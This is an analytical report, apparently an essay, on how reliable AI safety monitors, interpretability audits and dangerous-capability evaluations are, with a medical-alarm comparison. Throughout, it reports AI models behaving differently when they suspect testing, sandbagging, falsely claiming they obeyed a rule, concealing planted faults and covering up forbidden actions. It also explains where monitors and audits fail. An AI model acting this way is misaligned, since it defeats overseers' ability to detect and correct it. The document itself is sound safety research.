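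None of the four tests supported a claim that the alarm was valid. The first two supported the claim that the probe adds predictive value, and the two agent tests showed only that the information was present in the model. Gao explicitly does not argue "that activation monitors universally fail". The tests weren't a random sample of uses, so we can't use them to estimate how often probes fail. The agent tests used one small model, and the one with planted instructions had two fewer true cases than Gao's planned minimum. The audit is much stronger evidence against relying on AUROC to predict an alarm's performance than against any particular company's alarm. Anthropic, for example, ran Claude's probe in shadow use for a month and measured its flags on live traffic, which none of these tests could do.

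### Updates to the model

A good threshold may stop working when the model changes. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on two small open models, then updated the models in twelve ways without changing the probes. This gave 2,520 combinations of model, probe, update, layer and training run. Duan counted an AUROC drop of at least 0.05 as large.

Some updates only quantise a model, which means storing its numbers less precisely to make it cheaper to run. Quantisation caused a large drop in 1.9% of combinations, compared with about 43% for fine-tuning, which means training the model further on new examples. When Duan fine-tuned a model that was already quantised, the figure was 54%. After fine-tuning, about one probe in seven had an AUROC below 0.70, which Duan considered unusable. No probe fell that low after quantisation alone.

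The damage also depended on what the probe was meant to detect. Across all updates, 57% of probes for personal information had a large drop, compared with 36% of probes for harmful prompts and 8% of probes that separated unsafe requests from safe ones that merely sounded unsafe. For the harmful-prompt probes, the median fall in AUROC was only 0.024, but the share of harmful prompts they caught at a 1% false positive rate fell by a median of 10 percentage points. A developer who checked only the AUROC after an update could easily conclude that little had changed.

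These failures seem fairly easy to repair. New probes trained on the updated models recovered most of the lost performance, so the information was still there but the models represented it differently. Duan also fixed all 111 combinations that needed repair by realigning the new activations with the old ones, which required no newly labelled examples. It is harder to know that a probe needs repair. Duan recommends rechecking probes after any fine-tuning, which seems a reasonable minimum, although the experiments covered only simple linear probes on models much smaller than Gemini or Claude.

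Small numerical differences between runs are less of a problem. Computers round numbers as they calculate, and the rounding can depend on how many requests a chip processes together. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026) compared the scores that 768 probes gave the same inputs under different conditions of this kind. When the probes read only the user's prompt, 0.076% of their verdicts changed.

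The differences were larger once a model began to write. A tiny rounding difference can change one word, which then affects everything the model writes afterwards. With one common number format, changing the batch size made a quarter of the answers diverge by the twentieth token. Where the text had diverged, 12.9% of the probes' classifications changed, compared with at most 0.15% where it hadn't. Overall accuracy barely moved because changes in opposite directions cancelled out.

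Khatri's probes classified film reviews and spam messages, so the exact rates may not apply to misuse. But chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, which makes their answers vary even without rounding differences. A probe that scores an answer as the model writes it, as Claude's does, may well flag a request on one attempt and pass it on the next. Developers should therefore test such a probe on repeated attempts at the same request.

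### The Epic sepsis alert

US hospitals widely adopted an alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before outsiders had tested it properly. Early treatment of sepsis can save lives. Epic Systems, which sells medical records software, released the alarm in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals installed it. It uses a model that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that Epic built and validated the model with data from more than 400,000 patient encounters in three health systems.

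In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published an outside test of the Epic Sepsis Model in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, using records of 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults. The AUROC was 0.63, which the researchers called substantially worse than Epic's own figure, according to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. At a threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model raised an alert in 6,971 stays (18%) but still missed 1,709 of the 2,552 stays with sepsis.

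The model caught 843 cases of sepsis, a sensitivity of 33%, and 12% of the stays it flagged involved sepsis. Doctors gave antibiotics in good time anyway in 660 of the 843 cases. The alert might have helped the other 183 patients, or one for every 38 flagged stays.

Epic replied that the researchers had picked a low threshold, suitable for a team that wants to check many patients, and that each hospital has to tune the model before using it. A higher threshold would have reduced the false alarms, but it would also have missed more cases, and the model already missed two thirds of them at the low threshold. An AUROC of 0.63 means the model ranked patients poorly, which changing the threshold can't fix. Epic's better argument was that the 183 patients matter. Whether they justify the alerts depends on how much work each alert causes and whether staff keep paying attention after so many false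 ones.

Evaluations at other hospitals also found worse performance than Epic had reported. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined studies covering 922,754 patients or encounters and found an AUROC of 0.65, compared with Epic's reported range of 0.76 to 0.83. Results varied very widely between hospitals. A researcher quoted in University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that it defined sepsis using billing codes, which the Michigan team considered too imprecise. The team also disagreed with Epic about when sepsis begins.

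Another problem was that the original model used antibiotics as an input, and doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection. The computer scientist Jenna Wiens suggests in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) that some of the data behind the score reflect doctors' suspicions. A model that learns from those suspicions can predict sepsis quite accurately without giving doctors any new information. Gao's comparison with a text monitor checks for the same weakness in a probe.

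*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2022) reported that Epic had changed the model to improve its accuracy. Hospitals can adjust the new version using data from their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 patient encounters in four health systems (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2026). Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and it performed better than the old version at every site.

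The new version still raised many false alarms. When the researchers set each site's threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. These thresholds ranged from 14 to 37 on a 100-point scale, so a threshold that suited one hospital could have worked badly at another.

The results also depended heavily on what counted as one case. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives the new version an AUROC of 0.86 for whole hospital stays but 0.62 for individual predictions, with about 24 false alerts for every correct one. The figure for whole stays is useful to a hospital deciding which patients to put on a watchlist, but a nurse who has just received an alert needs to know how likely that alert is to be right.

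By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the new version for live predictions, and more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the original. In February 2026, about four years after the new version's release, Wong and colleagues published the first outside test of it across several health systems. Their study wasn't designed to show whether the alerts save lives.

### Silent trials

Hospitals can test an alarm before anyone relies on it. In a silent trial, a program scores real patients as they come in, and researchers record the scores without showing them to the patients' doctors. This is shadow use, and *Artificial intelligence in context* (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025) gives "shadow evaluation" as another name for it.

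*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a program at a children's hospital in Toronto that used ultrasound images of infants' swollen kidneys to predict which ones had a blockage that would need surgery. On images held back from the original data, it had an AUROC of 0.90. From August to December 2020, the researchers ran it on new patients without using its predictions in their care, and its AUROC was 0.50, no better than chance. It flagged all 523 kidneys, 387 of which had no blockage.

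The researchers first suspected that the patients had changed, because the new ones were younger and more of the blockages were on the right side. Adjusting for age and side made almost no difference. They then noticed that the original images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files. Saving the new images as JPEGs raised the AUROC to 0.85. They retrained the program with the new data and ran a second silent trial on 711 kidneys, in which the AUROC was 0.91. The program caught 97% of the blockages and correctly cleared 54% of the other kidneys.

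More testing on the original images would not have revealed the problem, because those images were all in the same format. A warning about the program's known limits wouldn't have covered it either, because nobody knew about it. The silent trial exposed the problem while doctors continued to treat the children as usual.

A hospital can learn more from shadow use than an AI developer usually can. The Toronto researchers later found out which children had surgery, so they could count misses as well as false alarms. A developer running a misuse probe in shadow mode rarely finds out which unflagged requests came from attackers.

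Hospitals don't always use this advantage. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 silent evaluations published between 2015 and 2025. Most reported AUROC or similar measures, but far fewer described checking the program's output against what was wrong with the patients. No formal guidelines existed for running such trials.

Silent trials are also harder to run after a hospital has started using an alarm. Wong and colleagues thought it would have been ideal to test both versions of the Epic model silently, but the four health systems already depended on sepsis alerts. They ran only the old version in the background while staff saw alerts from the new one. The researchers identified sepsis using doctors' orders for antibiotics and laboratory cultures. An alert might have prompted a doctor to place those orders, which could have made the new model look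 more accurate than it was. The recorded rate of sepsis didn't change after the switch, which suggests that any such effect was small.

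## Interpretability findings in audits before a model's release

Unlike the Toronto researchers, auditors who examine a new AI model before its release rarely learn what they missed. They look for dangerous tendencies, such as deceiving users or sabotaging the developer's work, and a tendency they miss may not become apparent for a long time. They get most of their evidence by watching the model in invented scenarios. Anthropic also examines the model's activations, partly because a model may behave better when it recognises that it is being tested.

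### Test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

In one of Anthropic's scenarios, a model learns that an engineer plans to replace it and is having an affair. The testers want to see whether the model blackmails the engineer. If it doesn't, that is reassuring only if the model would behave the same way in a real situation. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in 2025, often wrote that it suspected it was being tested.

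Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, the model's safety report, describes a search of the model's activations for features, which are patterns that correspond to recognisable ideas. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* reports that some features that seemed to represent artificial or test-like situations became active when the model read the blackmail emails. Anthropic's researchers then suppressed these features by steering, which means adding to or subtracting from a model's activations while it runs. Sonnet 4.5 mentioned tests much less often, and in some cases it misbehaved more.

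This suggests that the model's good behaviour depended partly on recognising the test. The evidence isn't conclusive, because steering can disturb a model in ways unrelated to tests. But an auditor doesn't need conclusive evidence to stop trusting a good result, and this was a precautionary use of interpretability. Anthropic was similarly cautious with its next model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It chose not to report full results for its blackmail scenario and two similar ones, because it expected the model to recognise them even when its output didn't mention this.

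In the same experiment, Sonnet 4.5 still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models with the features suppressed. This is reassuring, but using it to support a release is clearance use, which needs much stronger evidence. The researchers would have to know that they had suppressed all of the model's recognition of the test, including any part that their features didn't capture.

Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, says in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that the work influenced his team's turn towards more practical research.

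### How a natural language autoencoder works

Features are awkward to use because someone has to work out what each one means. In May 2026, Anthropic published a method that turns activations directly into text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues built it from three copies of the same language model (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026).

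The first copy is the target, the model under investigation. It reads some text, and the researchers record its activations for one token at one layer, usually about two thirds of the way through the model. These activations are a list of numbers, *h*.

The second copy, the verbaliser, receives *h* in place of one word in its prompt. It is not given the text that the target was processing. It writes a description, *z*, that is a few short paragraphs long.

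The third copy, the reconstructor, reads only *z* and tries to work out the original numbers. Its answer is another list, *ĥ*. The error is the squared distance between the two lists:

error = ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²

An algorithm trains both models to reduce this error. It makes the verbaliser more likely to write descriptions that led to accurate reconstructions, and adjusts the reconstructor so that its next attempt will be closer. The researchers report progress as the fraction of variance explained:

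FVE = 1 − (average error) / (average error from always guessing the mean activation)

An FVE of 0 means the descriptions are no better than having no description, and an FVE of 1 means perfect reconstruction.

The verbaliser writes nonsense at first because it has never received activations as input, so the researchers first train both models on an easier task. They show Claude Opus 4.5 passages and ask it to describe what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of each one. The verbaliser learns to produce these descriptions from the activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the descriptions. This gives an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4, which the main training then raises to between 0.6 and 0.8.

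### Why an accurate reconstruction doesn't make the text true

Nobody knows exactly what an activation represents, so the researchers can't reward the verbaliser for accurate descriptions. They instead reward it for text that helps the reconstructor rebuild the activation, which false text can also do.

In one test, the target read a passage about Korean historical records. The verbaliser's description mentioned the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, the annals of a Korean dynasty, although the passage didn't name them. This false detail would probably still lead a reconstructor to produce activations suited to Korean history, which is roughly its task. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured the effect by deleting claims from descriptions one at a time. Deleting true claims damaged the reconstruction most, but deleting false claims on a related subject damaged it more than deleting unrelated false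 claims. The differences were too noisy to be used to test any single claim.

The two models could also develop a private code. In early experiments without the easier task, some runs produced garbled text even as the FVE rose. The finished versions don't seem to have this problem. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their paragraphs or translating them into French made the reconstructions only slightly worse, so most of the useful information was in the ordinary meaning of the words.

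Another difficulty is that the verbaliser is a complete language model, so it can add details that usually accompany what it finds in the activations and report them as findings too. A linear probe only computes a weighted sum, which leaves much less room for unsupported details. The verbaliser also learned its style from Opus 4.5's guesses about another model's thinking, and the researchers accept that this introduced unknown biases.

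The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, even as FVE rose. The descriptions became more informative, and they improved on tests such as identifying a user's occupation from context.

### What the method found in Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used natural language autoencoders in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Their clearest success involved a visible fault in early versions of the model, which sometimes answered English questions in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one conversation, the autoencoders' descriptions referred to Russian before the user mentioned vodka and well before the model replied in Russian. When the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", the model still answered in Russian. They found the same pattern in four other conversations, each with a different language.

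The model seemed fixed on the idea that the user's first language wasn't English. The researchers suspected that someone had translated the questions in some training examples into English but left the answers in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples. This is very strong confirmation, because the examples exist whether or not the descriptions were accurate.

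In a second case, which was harder to settle, the researchers gave Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer is 491 and a calculation tool they had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. According to the descriptions, it had worked out the answer before using the tool and then relied on its own result. The researchers checked this with an attribution graph, which estimates how much each feature contributes to an output. The graph also showed an early answer ending in 91 that influenced the output more than the tool's result did.

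The descriptions also referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy and had not planned to deceive anyone. Their reading is reasonable, but the attribution graph supports only the account of where the number came from. The conclusion about intent depends on the absence of earlier references to deception, and the method can produce false references and presumably can also omit accurate ones.

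Anthropic also used the method on Claude Mythos Preview. The instructions for one training task forbade macros, which are shortcuts that stand for longer pieces of code. The model used one anyway and added a line to its program stating that it hadn't. It didn't explain why, but the descriptions referred to misleading the grader.

### Measuring awareness that the model doesn't mention

The Opus 4.6 audit also revisited test awareness. To measure it, the researchers picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each conversation and generated a description for each token. Another language model then judged whether any of the 50 descriptions referred to a test. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with this judge 97% of the time.

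Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports signs that the model was aware of being tested in 16% of runs of a test for destructive actions during coding, although the model never mentioned a test in writing. The figure was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, and below 1% on ordinary claude.ai conversations.

The last figure matters because one false reference among 50 descriptions flags the whole conversation. If each description had an independent 0.1% chance of a false reference, the method would falsely flag about 5% of conversations. It flagged a much smaller share of conversations from ordinary use. It flagged 2 of 50 conversations with Anthropic's coding tool, but both were about designing evaluations.

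Since nobody can observe what the model really registers, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the measure moved when it should:

- It was above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, including seven in which the model never mentioned a test.
- Steering the model towards the idea of a test raised it on all six evaluations they tried, and steering the other way lowered it.
- Rewriting the prompts of eleven evaluations to make them more realistic lowered it or left it unchanged, although several of the differences were small enough to be chance.

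These checks make it likely that the measure tracks something real, but they don't show that the model acted differently because of it. Some of the flagged descriptions mentioned only that a problem looked like one from SWE-bench, and a model can recognise a well-known benchmark problem without behaving any better. The verbaliser is a copy of Claude, so it might also recognise the type of problem and supply the label itself. The steering results best address that worry, because the researchers kept the prompts the same and changed only the activations.

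A low reading is much less informative than a high one. In the blackmail scenario, the method detected awareness of being tested less often than the model wrote about it. The method sampled only 50 tokens from a response several thousand tokens long, which explains part of the gap, but even descriptions of tokens right beside the written suspicion didn't mention it. The researchers recommend using the measure to compare evaluations, not to estimate how strongly a model suspects a test.

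The researchers could also test individual descriptions by editing them. In one experiment, the instructions contained a rule that rewarded even numbers, while the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers took the description of the activations just after the rule and changed "reward" to "penalty". They ran both versions of the description through the reconstructor, subtracted one result from the other and added the difference to the model's activations. The model then gave odd numbers much more often. A random change of the same kind didn't have this effect, so the description had captured something that affected the model's choice. But the behaviour was fragile, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through the version of the model that outside customers use.

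### How auditors allow for the errors

Some of the errors are easy to catch by checking the text. For example, one description quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appeared nowhere in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the general subject were more accurate than names and quotations, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it also appeared in the descriptions of nearby tokens. They therefore read for recurring themes and try to confirm anything important by another method.

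These rules come from claims about the text the model was reading. The researchers haven't shown that the rules also hold for claims about the model's reasoning, which are what auditors care about and can't look up. Repeated claims could mislead auditors here, because the verbaliser might make the same wrong guess from neighbouring activations, which have a lot in common.

The verbaliser writes about 500 tokens for every activation, so describing every token becomes impractical in conversations longer than about 10,000 tokens. Auditors therefore have to choose which tokens to examine. A model's activations may also contain information that no verbaliser can put into words.

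### Tests on models with planted faults

To find out how often audits work, researchers need models whose faults they already know. They can train a fault into a model, then ask an auditor who doesn't know about it to investigate. Anthropic did this with teams of human auditors in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). Fraser-Taliente and colleagues adapted the exercise to use an AI agent equipped with a natural language autoencoder as the auditor.

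The audited model was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. Its training data included documents about an invented study of reward models, which are programs that score a model's answers during training. The study listed 52 biases these programs supposedly had, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of them and to conceal that it was doing so. The auditing agent succeeded if it discovered that the model's odd habits came from what it had learned about reward models.

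Without access to the training data, agents won 12% to 15% of the time with the autoencoder and less than 3% of the time without it, even when they had other interpretability tools. The autoencoder mainly helped them see what the odd habits had in common, and didn't help them find significantly more of them.

The researchers had added a grading rule that gave more credit to evidence from inside the model, which may have slightly favoured their method. The result also depended on which layer they used. An autoencoder trained on a later layer produced descriptions of individual biases but none that mentioned reward models. An auditor who had chosen that layer could have concluded that the biases had no common cause.

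Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, tested auditing tools on a much wider range of faults. They trained 14 behaviours into Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. One version flatters its users, another subtly favours Russia's interests, and another gives only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic. For each behaviour, they combined two ways of planting it with two ways of training the model not to confess, which made 56 models.

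The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the model in every test, and in most tests it had one extra tool. At the end of each investigation it made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any described the planted behaviour. The researchers ran it 16 times on each model with each tool.

| What the agent had besides chat | Looks inside the model? | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
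| Raw text for the model to continue, with many openings from a helper model | No | 58.0% |
| The model's guesses at what a user would write, with a helper model | No | 53.2% |
| Forced openings for the model's answers, with a helper model | No | 51.6% |
| Nothing | No | 35.5% |
| Results from an automated set of test scenarios | No | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

The best tools were ways of prompting the model. Most of their advantage came from the helper model, since the same three techniques did no better than chat alone without it. When the agent had to use the techniques by itself, it often ignored them or used them badly.

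Tools that look inside the model raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had the weaker training against confession. When that training was stronger, the agent's success rate was about 3.5 to 4 percentage points lower with these tools than with chat alone. This counts against the argument that interpretability matters most when a model conceals something, because here the tools failed on the models that were hardest to get a confession from.

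A tool can also provide a good clue that the agent doesn't know how to use. One model cheated on programming problems by writing code that passed only the expected tests. A sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into features, found features for the input and output formats of programming contests. The agent responded with general questions about puzzles and missed the cheating. Steering models towards honesty made audits worse because the models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on them. Tests of a tool therefore have to include whoever will use it, and the tools might rank differently with a better auditor.

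AuditBench included activation oracles, which give written answers to questions about a model's activations, but not natural language autoencoders, a related tool. On one group of models that opposed AI regulation, activation oracles raised the agent's successes from 1 to 14 out of 16 runs, but with two of the prompting tools it succeeded in 15.

### Anthropic's test on overt saboteurs

Every model in AuditBench had a planted fault, so the results don't show how often the agent would wrongly flag a model without one. Anthropic included harmless models in a smaller test of its own audit process, described in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026). A person working with an automated auditing agent examined three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and two harmless ones, and identified all three saboteurs without flagging either harmless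 model.

The result is encouraging, but five models is a small sample. An audit that catches only 37% of saboteurs would still catch all three about one time in twenty. An audit that wrongly flags 78% of harmless models would clear both harmless ones about as often. The test can rule out a hopeless audit process but can't distinguish a good one from a mediocre one.

The saboteurs also had no training in concealment, so Treutlein and colleagues limit their conclusion to whether the audit would catch a current Claude model that was overtly trying to sabotage the company. Three months earlier, in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) had judged the risk of catastrophe from the company's deployed models acting on their own to be very low but not fully negligible. For a judgement like that, a model that hides its intentions is more worrying than an overt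 saboteur, and Treutlein and colleagues' test didn't cover that case.

### How far planted faults stand in for natural ones

Planted faults may be too easy to find. Researchers plant a fault by training a model on one narrow behaviour, and Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that such training changes a small, easily interpreted part of the model's activations. A fault that develops gradually during ordinary training could be spread more widely. The method of planting also greatly affects how often audits succeed. Across all the tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest group of models in AuditBench and 22.2% on the hardest, though both groups had the same 14 behaviours. Nobody knows which group is more like a future Claude or GPT model, so neither figure is an estimate of how often a real audit would succeed.

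Natural faults can be easier to investigate in other respects. The versions of Opus 4.6 that answered in Russian weren't hiding anything. The researchers knew what was wrong and wanted to know why, whereas the agent in AuditBench had to discover an unknown fault in a model trained not to reveal it. Being able to explain a known fault is therefore weak evidence that a method can find a hidden one.

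The natural cases also can't provide a success rate. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe several investigations that worked, but there is no count of the faults the audit missed in Opus 4.6. Planting faults is the only practical way to count misses, and it is most useful for showing that a tool fails. If a tool can't find a planted fault, there is little reason to trust it when it finds nothing in a new model. Finding the planted fault is weaker evidence that the tool works, because natural faults may look quite different.

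### From audits to monitors

By December 2026, Anthropic was using these methods beyond its audits. Lindsey reports that the interpretability team had moved from trying to fully explain neural networks to work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason was that Claude and other AI systems had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators needed to know why. OpenAI had also found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

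Tools that translate activations into text now underlie some of the monitors that Anthropic runs in production, according to Lindsey, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. That caution fits the evidence, because the tests on planted faults measured whether an investigator could find something wrong with a model, which is a different task from picking out the few conversations in which a model misbehaves. An auditor who reads a strange description can spend days searching the training data for an explanation, while a monitor has to assess each conversation as it comes. A monitor used alongside other checks can be useful even if it misses most cases, which is part of Nanda's argument for layering imperfect defences.

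## Dangerous-capability evaluations that cannot rule out a danger

An auditor who finds a strange pattern in a model's activations still has to work out what it means. Tests of dangerous abilities can be much easier to interpret when the model succeeds. If it breaks into a practice network, for example, then it can break into that network. A failure is harder to interpret, because either the model lacks the ability or the tester didn't find the right way to bring it out.

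### Why a failure proves less than a success

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, call a demonstrated ability a lower bound on what a model can do. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that is very worried about advanced AI. Even a lower bound has to be read with some care. A model that correctly answers 60% of a standard set of security questions will probably do about as well on other questions from that set, but it may do better or worse on the problems real attackers choose, which don't come from a standard set.

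A model's failure on a test doesn't put an upper bound on its capability, they argue, because there is no principled way to tell whether the testers got the best out of it. Someone else might train it a little further or give it better scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it use tools and check its own work. In one test, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a set of buffer overflows, a common kind of programming error. Another team then gave the same model new scaffolding, and it exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% when allowed several attempts. A developer who had cleared the model based on the first result would have underestimated its success rate by a factor of at least 14.

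This matters less if the worry is human misuse, because testers then need to find only what attackers could get the model to do, not everything it could ever do. Testers can gain an advantage over attackers by testing a version without safety training, or by training the model specifically on dangerous tasks. Barnett and Thiergart accept that this could work in principle if nobody steals the model, but they think testers are more likely to outdo amateurs than a hostile state.

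If the worry is a model that acts on its own, testers can't rule out a dangerous ability by failing to elicit it, since the model might use abilities that no human managed to elicit. The model might also sandbag, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. Testers can sometimes defeat sandbagging by training the model on correct answers, but they have no correct answers for a kind of attack that no human has thought of.

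### What several failures can show

All this is a good argument against treating a failed test as proof of safety. It's a weaker argument against treating it as evidence. Let *p* be the probability, before any testing, that a model has some dangerous ability, and let *s* be the test's sensitivity, here the chance that it brings out the ability if the model has it. After a failure,

probability that the model has the ability = *p*(1 − *s*) / (*p*(1 − *s*) + 1 − *p*)

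Suppose *p* is 20%. How far a failure lowers it depends on the quality of the test, and on whether several tests could all fail for the same reason:

| What the model failed | Remaining probability |
|---|---|
| One test with 5% sensitivity | 19% |
| One test with 50% sensitivity | 11% |
| One test with 90% sensitivity | 2.4% |
| Three independent tests with 50% sensitivity | 3.0% |
| The same three tests, with a 30% chance that a shared flaw defeats them all | 8.8% |
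| Any number of such tests, with the same chance of a shared flaw | Never below 7.0% |

Converging evidence can therefore greatly reduce the probability that a model is dangerous, and a developer doesn't need that probability to reach zero. But if all the tests share a flaw, more testing can reduce it only so far. Sandbagging is one example, since a model that sandbags on one test may well do so on all of them. Poor scaffolding is another, if the testers used it throughout.

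Developers can also leave a safety margin by testing for an easier ability than the one they fear. A model that can't carry out a simple break-in probably can't carry out a complicated one. Barnett and Thiergart object that the gap between the two abilities may be smaller than the developer expects, so that a model crosses it before the next round of tests. A single advance could also produce both abilities at once. And the margin has to allow for better scaffolding, which can make a model much more capable without new training.

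I don't think these objections defeat the argument for margins when a model is weak. A model that fails at tasks far easier than anything dangerous is still far from being dangerous. But the margin shrinks as models improve, when the developer needs it most, because the models pass the easy tests and the developer has to rely on harder ones that are closer to the real danger.

### Why Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4

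In May 2025, Anthropic's evaluations could no longer rule out a danger involving biological weapons. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary commitments, ties a model's safeguards to its abilities through a series of AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Earlier Claude models had needed only ASL-2. The policy required ASL-3 for a model that could significantly help someone with a basic technical education make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and use them.

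In one test, Anthropic asked people to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored about 25% on average, and those who could also use Claude Opus 4 without its safeguards scored about 63%. The trial was small, and a good written plan is far from a working weapon, but a score two and a half times as high is hard to dismiss. Anthropic decided it hadn't shown that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, but could no longer rule this out as it had for every earlier model. It released Opus 4 under ASL-3 and called the step precautionary and provisional.

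An inconclusive result was enough to justify this because adding a safeguard needs much less evidence than removing one. Let *q* be the probability that the model is dangerous enough to need the safeguards, *H* the harm they would then prevent, and *C* their cost. They are worth having if

*q* × *H* > *C*

If *H* is 1,000 times *C*, the safeguards are worthwhile at any probability above 0.1%. To justify leaving them out, Anthropic would have had to get *q* below 0.1%. Starting from 20%, the model would have had to fail eight independent tests in a row, each with 50% sensitivity. If the tests had the shared flaw in the table, no number of failures would be enough.

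Anthropic's first weapons classifiers made its models noticeably more expensive to run and blocked some legitimate questions. ASL-3 also added more than 100 security controls to make the model harder to steal, such as requiring two people to authorise some kinds of access and limiting how fast data can leave the company's systems. Controls like these slow down a company's own staff. Still, customers got the model, and most of them had no reason to ask about weapons. Holding back Opus 4 until Anthropic had settled the question would have been far worse for them.

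On the same day, Anthropic also used its tests to clear models. It released a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, under ASL-2 and concluded that Opus 4 didn't need ASL-4. People who used Sonnet 4 in the weapons trial had scored about 42%, also well above 25%. Anthropic may have been right to treat the two models differently, but the decision about Sonnet 4 needed stronger evidence than the decision about Opus 4 and got much less attention.

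A precaution also works only if it is switched on. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) describes Anthropic's disclosure in August 2026 that its bioweapon classifiers had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a security blog, the gap lasted eleven months without Anthropic noticing. Anthropic downgraded the verdict on weapons risk that it had published in February, before it knew about the gap, even though contractors are probably less likely to misuse a model than anonymous members of the public. No evaluation of the model could have revealed this problem, because the fault wasn't in the model.

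### How Anthropic's 2026 reports call a risk low

Anthropic faced the same uncertainty with Claude Opus 4.6, this time about whether the model could automate AI research. The model's system card describes such judgements as "difficult and subjective". Anthropic had therefore promised, as a precaution, to write a report on sabotage for every new frontier model more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model had crossed the threshold. In the resulting report, Anthropic nevertheless argued for clearing the model.

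Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Opus 4.6 deals with the danger that a model uses its access inside an organisation to tamper with systems or decisions, in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely. Anthropic puts this risk at "very low but not negligible". To get there, it argues for three claims about dangerous goals that a model pursues consistently across many situations:

- Anthropic's current training is unlikely to produce such goals.
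- An audit of Opus 4.6 found no evidence of them.
- Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide them from an audit like this one.

Several kinds of evidence support the first claim. Organisations had used earlier Claude models widely, including for important work, without seeing warning signs. Anthropic also had Opus 4.5 score the training tasks from 0 to 100 for how much they might encourage a model to seek power. Apart from a few cases where the grader failed to run, no task scored above 18. When Anthropic's researchers deliberately trained models to have bad goals, the models behaved inconsistently or readily confessed.

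Anthropic accepts that none of the three claims is enough by itself, but argues that together they make dangerous goals very unlikely. This is the converging-evidence reply to Barnett and Thiergart, and it's a serious one, but the three claims aren't independent. The clean audit means little unless the model is bad at hiding things, and part of the evidence for that is its poor performance on tests of secret sabotage and hidden messages. So a good deal of the argument depends on a failure to elicit a dangerous ability, which is the sort of evidence that Barnett and Thiergart distrust. The good record of earlier models has a similar weakness, and Anthropic concedes that a model could in principle do nothing noticeable for months because it can't risk getting caught.

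In April 2026, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview laid out the argument differently. A model has to attempt something harmful, and the attempt has to succeed:

risk = Pr(attempt) × Pr(success, given an attempt)

Audits and training records bear mainly on the first probability, and monitoring and security on the second. If each were 1%, the risk would be 1 in 10,000, though Anthropic doesn't give such numbers. The argument could go wrong because a model that has concealed bad goals from an audit is probably also better than average at getting past monitors. If such a model succeeded half the time, the risk would be 1 in 200. Anthropic describes its sources of evidence as "often independent", but it uses its tests of covert abilities to estimate both probabilities, so if those tests underestimated the model's abilities, both estimates would be too low.

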